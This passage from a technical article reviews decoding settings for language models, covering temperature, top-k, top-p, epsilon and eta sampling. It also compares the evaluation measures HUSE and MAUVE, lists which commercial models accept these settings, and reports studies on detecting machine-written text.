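Repeating this procedure for every model and type of text would take a lot of work, so it matters whether settings that work well for one also work well for others. Garces Arias and colleagues tested 60 settings on seven open models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters: GPT-2 XL, two versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek 7B, Qwen2 7B and Falcon 2 11B. The models continued news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories for 256 tokens, producing 2.2 million texts.

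The table shows averages over all the models and domains. The perplexities are conversions of the average log-probabilities under OPT-2.7B, assuming natural logarithms.

| Text | Perplexity | Diversity product | QText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 15.5 | 93.3 | 87.4 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 5.5 | 66.1 | 75.8 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.9 | 88.4 | 84.6 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 21.5 | 93.3 | 83.3 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 9.3 | 79.9 | 78.3 |
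| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 7.8 | 84.1 | 84.5 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 9.1 | 87.6 | 85.3 |

The measures disagree here too. The perplexity of human text falls between the values for temperatures of 0.9 and 1.0, but its diversity almost exactly matches the value at 1.0. Top-p at 0.95 has the highest QText of the decoder settings in the table, but its text is more predictable and repetitive than human text, so a value closer to 1 should match better. With GPT-2 Large, the same setting produced text that was slightly too unpredictable. The two studies used different scoring models and reference texts, so we can't attribute the change to better models alone. Garces Arias and colleagues didn't test any value of p between 0.95 and 1, and results were still improving at the top of the range.

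By QText and its components, every model did best at a temperature of 0.9 or 1.0 and at a top-p of 0.9 or 0.95. Top-k was less consistent across models. Most did well at k = 20 or 50, but Llama's scores fell at higher values. Bigger models did not always produce better text, and GPT-2 XL, the smallest and oldest of the seven, sometimes beat Llama with the same settings.

How much the type of text mattered depended on the decoder. With the newer Mistral version, top-p at 0.95 had a QText of 86.0 on stories, 87.2 on news and 83.2 on Wikipedia. Contrastive search was far less stable. It takes the k most probable tokens and picks the one that best balances probability against a penalty, weighted by α, for similarity to the preceding text. With α = 0.8 and k = 10, the same Mistral model scored 38.4 on Wikipedia and 9.5 on stories. With α = 0.6 and k = 10, readers liked its news text best, but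 a published example of a story generated with those values consists of typesetting code.

The readers' rankings are weak evidence about whether settings transfer, because they covered only one prompt per domain. Top-p at 0.95 with Mistral was encouragingly among the five best-ranked combinations in all three domains, but a different prompt could have changed the order. The study also leaves out other languages, fine-tuned models, and combinations of temperature with truncation. Every text had the same maximum length, so the study can't show whether the settings would work as well for longer texts. The earlier Mirostat experiments give reason to doubt that they would, since the average surprise drifted over 900 tokens under many fixed settings.

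Later work adjusts the decoding settings during generation to avoid having to search for them. *GUARD* (Ding, Garces Arias and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of contrastive search that sets k and the strength of a repetition penalty at every step, based on how the entropy of the current prediction compares with recent and longer-term values. When entropy is steady, k is about 10, and it always stays between 5 and 15.

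The GUARD paper reports a good balance between coherence and diversity on six open models and the same three domains, with support from human readers and GPT-4. It also reports that the two remaining parameters, which control how the decoder averages past entropy, made little difference. However, the limits of 5 and 15 are also settings, carried over from earlier work. GUARD also doesn't aim to match the statistics of a particular reference text, so a user who wants that would still have to compare the output with the reference.

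GUARD penalizes repetition by multiplying a token's probability by α, a number between 0 and 1, once for each earlier appearance of that token. A higher α therefore weakens the penalty, although the paper describes it as strengthening the penalty.

### Which current systems accept these settings

People who run open-weight models on their own computers can use any of these settings, but OpenAI and Anthropic no longer let users choose them for several of their models.

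OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two models don't support the settings. The same rule applies to log-probabilities, which a user would need to measure the output's perplexity under the model that wrote it. With reasoning on, a user can measure perplexity only with a separate scoring model.

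Anthropic restricted the settings in stages. In 2025, it told users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set temperature or top-p, but not both. Claude Opus 4.7 launched on April 16, 2026, according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*. Any non-default value of temperature, top-p or top-k causes an error on that model and on Claude Opus 5, as Anthropic's *Migration guide* explains. The same restrictions apply to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

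Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* warn that these parameters can also cause errors on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them, but a note from November 2026 adds that text Sonnet 4.6 generates with non-default values might not carry Anthropic's watermark for AI-generated text.

| Model | Effect of a custom temperature or top-p |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Unsupported |
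| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Works only with reasoning effort "none" |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 | Error |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Possible error |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Works |
| Open-weight models on the user's own computer | Works |

A service that relays requests to a model can hide the model's restrictions on decoding settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, requests to Claude Sonnet 5 through its service succeed, but the settings have no effect. A user who compared ten temperatures this way would get ten batches of text from the same distribution, and one temperature would score best only by chance. A quick test is to send one open-ended prompt 20 times at a temperature close to 0 and 20 times at 1. If the setting works, the low-temperature texts should be much more alike than those generated at 1.

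## Single scores that compare generated and human text as a whole

Anyone who compares perplexity, repetition and Zipf's coefficient separately has to decide how much each one counts. HUSE and MAUVE make that decision unnecessary by each giving a single score, from 0 to 1, for a collection of generated texts compared with a collection of human ones. A higher score means the collections are more alike.

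### HUSE: a classifier with two clues

Readers can judge whether a text is good, but not whether a model can produce the full range of human writing. A model that copied sentences from its training data would impress them, though it could write nothing new. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, introduced HUSE to catch both bad writing and missing variety. It uses a classifier that tries to tell human texts from generated ones:

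HUSE = 2 × the classifier's error rate

If the two kinds of text are indistinguishable, the classifier is wrong half the time and HUSE is 1. If the classifier is never wrong, HUSE is 0.

The best possible classifier would need only two numbers for each text: its probability under the model and decoding settings, and its probability among human texts. It would label a text as human whenever the second was higher. Software can calculate the first, but nobody knows the second, so HUSE instead uses twenty crowdworkers' average rating of how typical the text is. For sentences from Reddit, the average rating had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentence appeared. HUSE's classifier finds the 16 texts most similar to a given one in average log-probability and rating, and predicts the label that most of them have.

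A better classifier would make fewer errors and lower the score, so HUSE is an upper limit on how alike the texts are. A low score shows that the texts differ, but a high score may only mean that the difference doesn't show up in the two clues.

The score also splits into HUSE-Q, for quality, and HUSE-D, for diversity. HUSE-Q is the score when the classifier uses only the ratings. HUSE-D is 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q, and it falls when adding the model's probabilities makes the classifier more accurate. Hashimoto and colleagues used both to test the effect of temperature on two tasks.

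| Task and temperature | HUSE | HUSE-Q | HUSE-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines, 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| News headlines, 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Replies in casual chat, 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Replies in casual chat, 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

Ratings alone would favour the lower temperature in both tasks, but the overall score falls because the output becomes less varied. At a temperature of 0.7, for example, the headline model had almost no chance of writing "NFL's Bills shake up front office", because "front office" is an unusual name for a team's management.

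### HUSE scores for GPT-2

When Holtzman and colleagues first applied HUSE to top-k and top-p, the scores were close to zero, even though readers liked the texts. This happened because truncation gives zero probability to any human text with a token outside the permitted set, so the classifier can rule out the model as its source. If 1% of the tokens in human text fell outside the set, only 13% of 200-token texts would contain no such token.

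Their solution was to mix some of the model's full distribution p back into the truncated distribution q:

smoothed probability = 0.9 × q + 0.1 × p

For the test, they generated 200 texts per decoder from this mixture and collected 20 ratings per text. The table shows the results alongside the difference in average surprise between each decoder's text and human text, calculated from the perplexities given earlier.

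| Decoder | HUSE | Classifier's error rate | Gap in bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.97 | 48.5% | +0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 0.94 | 47.0% | +0.16 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.79 | 39.5% | −0.27 |
| Pure sampling | 0.67 | 33.5% | +0.88 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.19 | 9.5% | −0.85 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 0.08 | 4.0% | −1.83 |

The difference between the top two scores could easily be due to chance. If the classifier received 200 human texts as well as the 200 generated ones, a score near 1 would have a standard error of about 0.05. Both scores differ from the score for pure sampling by too much for chance to explain.

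HUSE ranks the decoders in almost the same order as the size of their perplexity gaps. Log-probability is one of its two inputs, so HUSE is not independent evidence that matching human perplexity works. The one exception is that pure sampling scores far higher than top-k at 40, although their gaps are about the same size. The smoothing probably contributes to this. It mixes in 10% of the full distribution, so a human word outside the top 40 keeps only a tenth of its original probability, which adds 3.3 bits of surprise and makes the text easy to recognise as human. Mixing in 1% would add 6.6 bits, so the scores of truncated decoders depend partly on an arbitrary choice.

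The typicality ratings are also less certain here than in the original work. Crowdworkers can judge how common a short Reddit sentence is, but a 200-token passage is almost always unique, so nobody can check its rating against its real frequency.

### MAUVE: comparing two collections by kind of text

MAUVE needs neither readers nor the model's probabilities, so it also works with services that hide them. Pillutla and colleagues designed it to measure two errors at once: writing texts that people would not write, and failing to write texts that people would. The calculation has four steps:

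1. Collect human and generated texts, usually 5,000 of each.
2. Turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style. GPT-2 Large does this by default.
3. Sort all the embeddings together into 500 clusters of similar texts.
4. Compare the share of human texts in each cluster, P, with the share of generated texts, Q.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(Q ‖ P) is large when the model often writes a kind of text that people rarely write. D(P ‖ Q) is large when the model neglects a kind that people do write. Either one is infinite if a cluster contains only one sort of text, so MAUVE compares both distributions with a mixture of the two:

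R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q

For each λ between 0 and 1, it plots a point with the coordinates

x = exp(−c × D(Q ‖ R_λ)) and y = exp(−c × D(P ‖ R_λ))

The constant c is normally 5. As λ changes, the points trace a curve that shows the trade-off between the two errors. MAUVE is the area under this curve. If P and Q are identical, every point is at (1, 1) and the area is 1.

Suppose there are only two clusters, recipes and news, and human texts are split equally between them. A model that writes 80% news and 20% recipes gets a MAUVE score of about 0.88. A model that writes only news gets about 0.28.

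### How well MAUVE agrees with readers

With GPT-2 XL, Pillutla and colleagues found MAUVE scores of 0.02 for greedy decoding, 0.88 for pure sampling and 0.94 for top-p. They also tested perplexity with an adversarial decoder, which picked the first 15% of the tokens at random from the vocabulary, then chose the rest to bring the running perplexity as close as possible to that of human text. Its texts came within 0.05 of human perplexity and 0.03 of the human Zipf's coefficient, but their MAUVE score was only 0.06.

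To compare the score with human opinion, they generated text from four sizes of GPT-2, each with pure sampling and with top-p. Then 214 crowdworkers read pairs of continuations and chose the more natural, interesting or sensible one. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the crowdworkers' ranking of the eight combinations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Measure | Human-like | Interesting | Sensible |
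|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 0.952 | 0.810 | 0.857 |
| Zipf's coefficient | 0.833 | 0.524 | 0.690 |
| Perplexity | 0.810 | 0.643 | 0.738 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.524 |
| Repetition | −0.167 | −0.143 | −0.071 |

MAUVE agreed best with readers on all three questions. With only eight combinations to rank, a correlation of 0.952 means that two pairs of neighbours in the ranking swapped places. The test also involved large differences, such as those between the smallest and largest GPT-2, so it offers little evidence that MAUVE could choose between a top-p of 0.92 and 0.95, the sort of choice a user faces when tuning.

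### What changes a MAUVE score

The choice of embedding model and clusters affects the scores much more than the rankings. When Pillutla and colleagues replaced GPT-2 Large with RoBERTa, another language model, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.993, though using RoBERTa penalized small models more and greedy decoding less. The rankings also stayed almost unchanged with 100 to 5,000 clusters and with two other clustering methods. Changing c alters all the scores but not their order.

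The MAUVE score depends on the number of texts because small samples differ by chance. Suppose someone compares two independent batches of human text that fall into 500 equally common clusters. With 5,000 texts in each batch, the expected score is about 0.96. With 1,000, it is about 0.5, because each cluster has two texts per batch on average and many clusters are missing from one of the batches. Scores are therefore comparable only between samples of the same size, and small samples need fewer clusters.

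MAUVE scores also depend on text length. For every size of GPT-2, they fell as the texts grew longer, which fits the common observation that long generated texts tend to wander. A score for 256-token texts is therefore weak evidence of how the same settings perform at 1,000 tokens. However, quality appeared to improve with length when measured by Fréchet distance, another way to compare embeddings.

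For these reasons, scores from different studies aren't directly comparable. On Wikipedia articles, Ding and colleagues found a MAUVE score of 84 out of 100 for Llama-3-8B with top-p, while Cai, Lin and colleagues reported 29 for Llama-3.1-8B with tuned top-p in *Auxiliary-Hyperparameter-Free Sampling* (2025).

### What one number hides

A single score makes it easy to rank 60 settings without choosing weights for the separate measures. But it doesn't show what is wrong with a setting or how to fix it. For example, GPT-2's HUSE score was 0.67 with pure sampling, which made the text too unpredictable, and 0.79 at a temperature of 0.9, which made it too predictable. A researcher couldn't identify either problem from the HUSE scores, but could from perplexity, and could then try a temperature in between.

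MAUVE has the same limitation. In the example above, a model that wrote only news scored 0.28 because it never wrote recipes. If people wrote only news and the model wrote half news and half recipes, the score would still be 0.28, because swapping P and Q leaves the area unchanged. Yet the first model might need looser truncation and the second tighter. The full curve distinguishes the two cases, as HUSE-Q and HUSE-D do for HUSE, but papers usually report only the single score.

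MAUVE can also miss faults within a cluster. If a model's recipes left out half the ingredients but were still assigned to the recipe cluster, the score would not change.

### Ranking settings only where the measures agree

Another approach keeps the measures separate. In *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation* (2024), Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues tried this on 1.8 million texts from 354 combinations of six models and 59 decoding settings. For each prompt, one combination ranked above another only if it was better on at least one of coherence, diversity and perplexity and worse on none. Two combinations with identical values tied. If each was better on a different measure, the two were incomparable.

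One combination beat the other consistently across prompts in only a very small share of the 124,962 ordered pairs. Garces Arias and colleagues then compared two ways of summarising the results for 1,314 Wikipedia prompts.

The first was a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each combination a strength based on how often it wins. It nearly always produces a complete ranking. The four strongest combinations all used contrastive search with Mistral 7B, with strengths of 0.047, 0.037, 0.035 and 0.030. These values imply that the top combination would beat the runner-up in only 56% of the comparisons that had a winner.

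The second method, union-free generic depth, treats the results for each prompt as a partial ranking and finds the most typical one. For the same four combinations, that ranking placed none above any other, so the order from the first method had little support in the results for individual prompts. But the second method is so slow that it was applied to only those four combinations.

These comparisons treated lower perplexity and higher diversity as better, so they did not measure closeness to human text. Coherence here is average log-probability under a separate model, so predictable text scores better on two of the three measures. The same rule can use distances from the human values instead. Applying it to the perplexity, self-BLEU, Zipf's coefficient and repetition rate of the nine GPT-2 decoders discussed earlier eliminates five. Top-p at 0.95, top-k at 640, pure sampling and randomised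 beam search remain, because each is closer to human text than the others on at least one measure or ties with them where it is not. The rule makes a useful shortlist, but one small advantage keeps a setting on it, even if that advantage could be due to chance.

### A statistical test for the shortlist

Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, added a significance test and human ratings. They used 50 prompts from Wikipedia and Wikinews. Each prompt had one human continuation and five generated by Qwen 2.5 7B, one each with beam search, contrastive search, and temperature, top-k and top-p sampling.

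Each of the 300 texts had three scores. Two of the paper's authors each rated it from 1 to 5 without knowing its source, and the third score was Q*Text, a weighted average of coherence, diversity and perplexity with penalties for extreme values. Differences in Q*Text have a meaningful size, but a step from 2 to 3 on a rating scale may not equal a step from 4 to 5. The method therefore considers every way of combining the scores that is consistent with the order of the ratings and the size of the Q*Text differences. One source dominates another if its average is at least as high under all these combinations. Sources that no other source strictly dominates form the shortlist, which the paper calls the GSD-front.

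The human texts belonged on the shortlist. The test compared them with each decoder in turn, and all five results were significant at the 5% level. This means no decoder was better than people in every respect, but it doesn't show that people were better than any of the decoders or identify which decoder came closest. The overall result would also lose significance if more than one of the 50 prompts came from a different population. With only 50 prompts and two expert raters, the study is better seen as a demonstration of the method than as a guide to settings.

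### Samplers that claim to need no tuning

If a decoder could set its own truncation threshold, users would have less need for any of these scores. Two recent methods calculate the threshold from the probabilities at each step. *p-less Sampling* keeps every token whose probability is at least

L = Σ_v p_v²

This is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. It is high when one token has most of the probability and low when the probability is spread over many tokens.

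Entropy equilibrium sampling, which Cai and colleagues introduced, adds tokens in order of probability. It keeps the largest number k for which

H_k / log k ≥ P_k

P_k is the total probability of the top k tokens. H_k is the entropy of those tokens after their probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, so H_k / log k equals 1 when the k tokens are equally likely. For k = 1, the left side is defined as 1.

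For the five tokens used earlier, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03, L is 0.34, so p-less sampling keeps only the first. Entropy equilibrium sampling keeps two, because the two sides are 0.92 and 0.75 at k = 2 but 0.89 and 0.90 at k = 3. At a temperature of 2, p-less sampling keeps two tokens and entropy equilibrium sampling keeps four. The user still has to choose the temperature, and neither formula uses human text.

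P-less sampling works well at high temperatures. In a story-writing test with the chat version of Llama-2-7B, an automated judge compared each method's stories with those from pure sampling. At a temperature of 1, p-less sampling won 55% of the comparisons and top-p won 62%. At a temperature of 2, p-less sampling won 66% and top-p won none. With Mistral-7B, p-less sampling already had the highest win rate of the methods at a temperature of 1, winning 69% of its comparisons.

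Human judgments were less decisive. Six people, three of whom wrote the paper, compared stories from p-less sampling at a temperature of 2 with stories from pure sampling. Leaving out ties, p-less sampling won 58.8% of the majority votes. The published percentages are consistent with 40 wins out of 68, and a margin that large would occur nearly one time in five if the two methods were equally good. Pure sampling is also a weak baseline, and beating it does not show that the stories resemble human ones.

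Cai and colleagues used MAUVE to measure how close generated continuations of Wikipedia articles were to human text. They tuned top-k and top-p separately at each temperature. Scores are out of 100.

| Model and temperature | Entropy equilibrium | Top-k | Top-p | No truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1.0 | 15.0 | 24.8 | 29.1 | 25.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1.2 | 14.7 | 22.9 | 13.4 | 2.9 |
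| Llama-3.1-8B, 1.5 | 29.4 | 27.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1.0 | 29.9 | 34.6 | 26.0 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1.2 | 33.7 | 29.4 | 19.3 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1.5 | 30.7 | 29.4 | 22.4 | 21.8 |

Entropy equilibrium sampling did well with Qwen at every temperature. With Llama, its score almost doubled between temperatures of 1.0 and 1.5, so a user who wants text close to human writing still has to tune the temperature. It probably truncated too much at a temperature of 1.0, where its diversity product was 35%, compared with 57% for top-p.

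People and a language model then judged the Llama texts generated at a temperature of 1.0. Each comparison used 50 pairs, and the table shows how often entropy equilibrium sampling was judged better, equal or worse in quality.

| Compared with | Human judges | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 4 / 36 / 10 | 0 / 1 / 49 |
| Top-p | 11 / 29 / 10 | 17 / 9 / 24 |
| Top-k | 11 / 30 / 9 | 14 / 8 / 28 |

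Cai and colleagues take the 36 ties with human text as a sign that entropy equilibrium sampling can approach human quality in some contexts. This is doubtful, because the judges also called most pairs equal when the opponent was top-p or top-k, and the method's texts had a MAUVE score of only 15. The three-point scale let judges prefer a text only if it was clearly superior, which may have hidden smaller differences. Claude almost always preferred the human texts, but this isn't conclusive because they came from Wikipedia and Claude may have seen them in training. On diversity, the two kinds of judge agreed more closely. People preferred the human text in 26 pairs and the generated text in 8, while Claude preferred the human text in 44 and the generated text in none.

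## What a close match leaves out: word choice, coherence and sameness across texts

Perplexity, repetition and Zipf's coefficient each summarise many words or texts at once, so a setting can come close to the human value on all three and still make many of the words people chose impossible to generate. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens.

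### Human words that a decoder can't produce

The exclusion rate is the share of tokens in human text that a truncation rule would have made impossible to generate. A model reads the human text and predicts each token from the ones before it. If V_t is the set of tokens that the rule would keep at position t, and the text has T tokens, then

exclusion rate = (1/T) × (number of positions where the human token is not in V_t)

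Suppose the tokens of a five-token sentence rank 1st, 3rd, 1st, 60th and 2nd among the model's predictions. Top-k sampling with k = 10 would exclude only the fourth token, an exclusion rate of 20%, and k = 100 would exclude none.

Garcés Arias and colleagues calculated the rate for 5,261 English texts with five open models: GPT-2 XL, Qwen2-7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Falcon 2 11B.

| Setting | Fiction | News | Wikipedia | Average |
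|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% | 15.7% | 20.4% | 18.1% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.0% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 8.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.6 | 28.1% | 28.5% | 29.6% | 28.7% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 7.4% | 8.7% | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 3.5% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| Top-p, p = 0.99 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Even at a p of 0.95, sampling would exclude about eight tokens, on average, from a 200-token passage of human text. Three quarters of the human tokens were among the model's top five candidates, but about one in 18 ranked below 100th.

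The true exclusion rates may be higher, because the models had probably seen the fiction and the Wikipedia articles in training. Garcés Arias and colleagues checked this with a news report from January 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Top-k with k = 10 excluded 24.6% of its tokens with GPT-2 XL and 14.8% with Qwen2-7B, but one passage is too little evidence to show whether training exposure lowered the other rates.

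Most of the exclusion of human tokens results from the truncation rule itself. If a model's probabilities were exactly right, the share of human tokens excluded would equal, on average, the probability that the rule removes. The two were close in a second analysis of the same texts, where top-k at 10 removed 18% of the probability and excluded 18.8% of the human tokens, and top-k at 50 removed 8% and excluded 8.1%. The exclusion rates are therefore not evidence that models predict human words badly.

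On human text, the total probability in the tail was about right on average. This also complicates the usual argument for truncation, that models leave too much probability there. The harm probably comes from how a model divides that total among individual tokens, or from errors that build up as it continues its own text.

Human text provides no target value for the exclusion rate. Pure sampling excludes nothing, yet the text it produced with GPT-2 Large was far too unpredictable. The rate is more useful for comparing decoding rules that do equally well in other ways.

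Top-k sampling excludes content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, more often than function words, such as "the" and "of". In a separate analysis of 600 passages with three smaller GPT-2 models, top-k at 10 excluded 42.4% of the tokens in content words but only 12.0% of those in function words. At k = 50 the rates were 24.4% and 2.7%, a proportionally larger drop for function words. One would expect content words to be excluded more often, since hundreds of verbs can follow "she" but few prepositions can follow "depends". At k = 10, the rates were above 50% for adverbs, verbs and adjectives, and about 35% for nouns and names. Counting tokens instead of words may have lowered the rate for names, because the later pieces of a long name are easy to predict from the first.

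### Rules that set a floor on probability

Top-p excludes words partly because it stops adding them as soon as their total probability reaches a fixed value, p. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) gives an example in which GPT-2 Large assigns "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so top-p at 0.95 excludes every other next word. Top-p can exclude a word with a probability of up to 1 − p in this way, which is high for one word in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

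Hewitt and colleagues describe a model's prediction as a mixture:

model = λ × true distribution + (1 − λ) × noise

The noise is spread almost evenly over the vocabulary, so it gives each word very little probability. If a word has a substantial probability, that probability must come from the true distribution, so a truncation rule should keep the word. Epsilon sampling does this by keeping every token whose probability is above a fixed floor, ε.

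A fixed floor fails when many words are plausible. If ε is 0.0009, no more than 1,111 tokens can be above it at once, whereas top-p keeps more than ten thousand after the single word "The". Eta sampling lowers the floor when the model is uncertain:

η = min(ε, √ε × exp(−h))

Here h is the entropy of the prediction, calculated with natural logarithms. If the prediction is as uncertain as a choice among N equally likely tokens, exp(−h) is 1/N. With ε at 0.0009, √ε is 0.03. For N = 10, the second term is 0.003, which is larger than ε, so the floor stays at 0.0009. For N = 1,000, the second term is 0.00003, which becomes the new floor.

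Garcés Arias and colleagues compared these rules with top-p and locally typical sampling, which favours tokens whose surprise is close to the expected value. The table comes from their second analysis, where the figures for top-p are slightly higher than those above.

| Rule | Average number of candidates | Probability removed | Human tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 86 | 8% | 8.8% |
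| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 211 | 4% | 4.7% |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0003 | 91 | 4% | 4.2% |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | 89 | 5% | 5.3% |
| Typical, threshold 0.9 | 91 | 8% | 8.8% |
| Typical, threshold 0.2 | 8 | 54% | 54.9% |

With about 90 candidates, epsilon sampling excluded half as many human tokens as top-p at 0.9. Garcés Arias and colleagues say that probability floors admit more words where many are plausible. This is true of eta sampling, but epsilon sampling admits fewer, as the example of "The" shows.

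Simple arithmetic explains the result better. For a given average number of candidates, a single fixed probability floor keeps at least as much probability as any other rule. Any other rule keeps some tokens below the floor in place of tokens above it, and swapping them would raise the total. The exclusion rate closely follows the probability removed, so a fixed floor should also exclude the fewest human tokens.

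Typical sampling has no such advantage. It keeps a different set of tokens than top-p does, but it also stops at a fixed total probability, so it removes about as much. In the earlier story-writing test with a version of GPT-2 Large, a typical sampling threshold of 0.2 came closest to human perplexity, but with these five models, the same threshold would have made more than half of human word choices impossible.

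Floors can also reduce repetition. Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large openings that ended in a repeated phrase. With top-p, 47% of the continuations kept repeating it, compared with 23% for epsilon sampling and 26% for eta sampling.

### Telling generated text from human text

If truncation changes word choice, a program should be able to detect it. Garcés Arias and colleagues tested this on 1,862,394 texts that six open models generated with 59 decoding settings. Their classifiers used only two numbers for each text. The first was predictability, measured as the average log-probability of the text's tokens under a separate model, OPT-2.7B. The second was the diversity product, which falls as a text repeats more n-grams.

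They measured success by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen generated text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The three types of classifier averaged between 0.968 and 0.974 across all models, settings and kinds of text.

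An AUC this high is possible even when the averages match. If half the generated texts are too predictable and the other half too unpredictable, their average can equal the human one while a classifier distinguishes nearly all of them from human texts. In this respect, AUC is a stricter test than comparing averages.

Looser truncation generally made detection harder. As p rose from 0.6 to 0.95, the AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.935. With top-k, it fell from 0.988 at k = 1 to 0.924 at k = 15, but rose to 0.955 at k = 50. A higher k always excludes fewer human tokens, so exclusion can't be the whole explanation. The generation software may have applied its own default truncation on top of the stated setting, so a text labelled p = 0.95 could have come from a tighter rule. Some of the lowest AUCs came from sampling at a temperature of 1, including 0.53 for one classifier on news texts from Falcon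 2.

A classifier trained only on text from GPT-2 XL performed almost as well on five newer models as classifiers trained on each model's own text, with an average AUC of 0.949 against 0.950. This suggests that the models share a signature, and truncation is a plausible cause.

Garcés Arias and colleagues tested the link with exclusion more directly by generating new texts from two models, applying each rule on its own. The table shows how the AUC of a random forest classifier differed from its value for top-p at 0.9.

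| Rule | Qwen2-7B: excluded | Qwen2-7B: change in AUC | GPT-2 XL: excluded | GPT-2 XL: change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 9.2% | 0 | 9.2% | 0 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0003 | 4.1% | −0.139 | 6.1% | +0.011 |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | 5.3% | −0.113 | 7.0% | −0.030 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0009 | 6.5% | −0.066 | 9.7% | +0.075 |
| Eta, ε = 0.002 | 6.9% | −0.046 | 8.9% | +0.028 |
| Typical, threshold 0.9 | 9.2% | −0.002 | 9.2% | −0.006 |

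Qwen2-7B's text was harder to detect when the rule excluded fewer human tokens. GPT-2 XL did not show this pattern. With ε at 0.0003, its text became slightly easier for the random forest to detect but much harder for logistic regression, whose AUC fell by 0.105. Logistic regression can separate the texts only with a straight line, while a random forest can pick out texts that are unusual in either direction. A weaker model with a wider choice of words may have produced some texts that were too predictable and others that were too erratic.

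*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* also finds that the accuracy of detectors depends strongly on the decoding settings.

Ding and colleagues argue that removing less of the tail would not fix a bigger fault, the overuse of the one or two most probable tokens. Their evidence comes from Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model. In the models Garcés Arias and colleagues measured, the top ten tokens held 82% of the probability and accounted for about 81% of human choices, so those models did not give their top tokens, as a group, too much probability. Overuse of likely words may come mostly from post-training and truncation, which gives the removed probability to the tokens that remain.

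### Harder to detect, but no better to read

A setting that makes text harder to detect as machine-written has brought its statistics closer to those of human text, but that doesn't make the text better. Across 300 rated texts, Garcés Arias and colleagues found a Spearman rank correlation of 0.097 between a text's rating and their classifier's estimate of the probability that it was machine-written. Chance alone could produce a correlation that far from zero in a sample of this size.

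The ratings come from Garces Arias and colleagues' GSD-front study and have weaknesses because it used one model and two raters. Still, the sample is large enough to make a strong correlation unlikely.

Averages by decoder show why the relationship is so weak. Beam search was the easiest to detect and had the lowest average rating, 2.00 out of 5. Some contrastive search settings were among the hardest to detect, with an AUC as low as 0.53, but contrastive search averaged only 2.30. Human text averaged 3.26. The comparison is only suggestive, because raters did not see the setting with the lowest AUC, and that AUC came from logistic regression.

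The adversarial decoder in the MAUVE study is clearer evidence that nonsense can have human-like statistics. But the two features do identify many bad texts. For one Wikipedia prompt about an officer's career, Llama 3.1 with beam search listed one battalion after another, and Qwen 2 with an extreme contrastive setting produced misspelled fragments. The classifier gave the first text a 1.00 probability of being machine-written and the second 0.88.

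### Facts and long-range structure

None of the measures checks whether a text is true. An article that gives the wrong year for a battle can have the same perplexity, repetition rate and word frequencies as one that gives the right year.

Decoding settings can still affect accuracy, and sometimes a setting that improves word choice reduces it. When Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large a prompt that called for the capital of a country, top-p allowed only the correct city, while epsilon and eta sampling also allowed wrong ones. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.97. Top-p at 0.95 would always choose it, but a probability floor low enough to allow all the alternatives would produce an error 3% of the time. In a text with 30 such facts, the chance of at least one error would be 60%. The rule that keeps more of the words humans use is therefore the better choice for a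 story, but not for an encyclopedia article.

The measures also barely reflect how coherent a long text is. Swapping the chapters of a novel would hardly change any of the scores. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* similarly argues that perplexity captures short-range patterns but not the coherence of a text as a whole.

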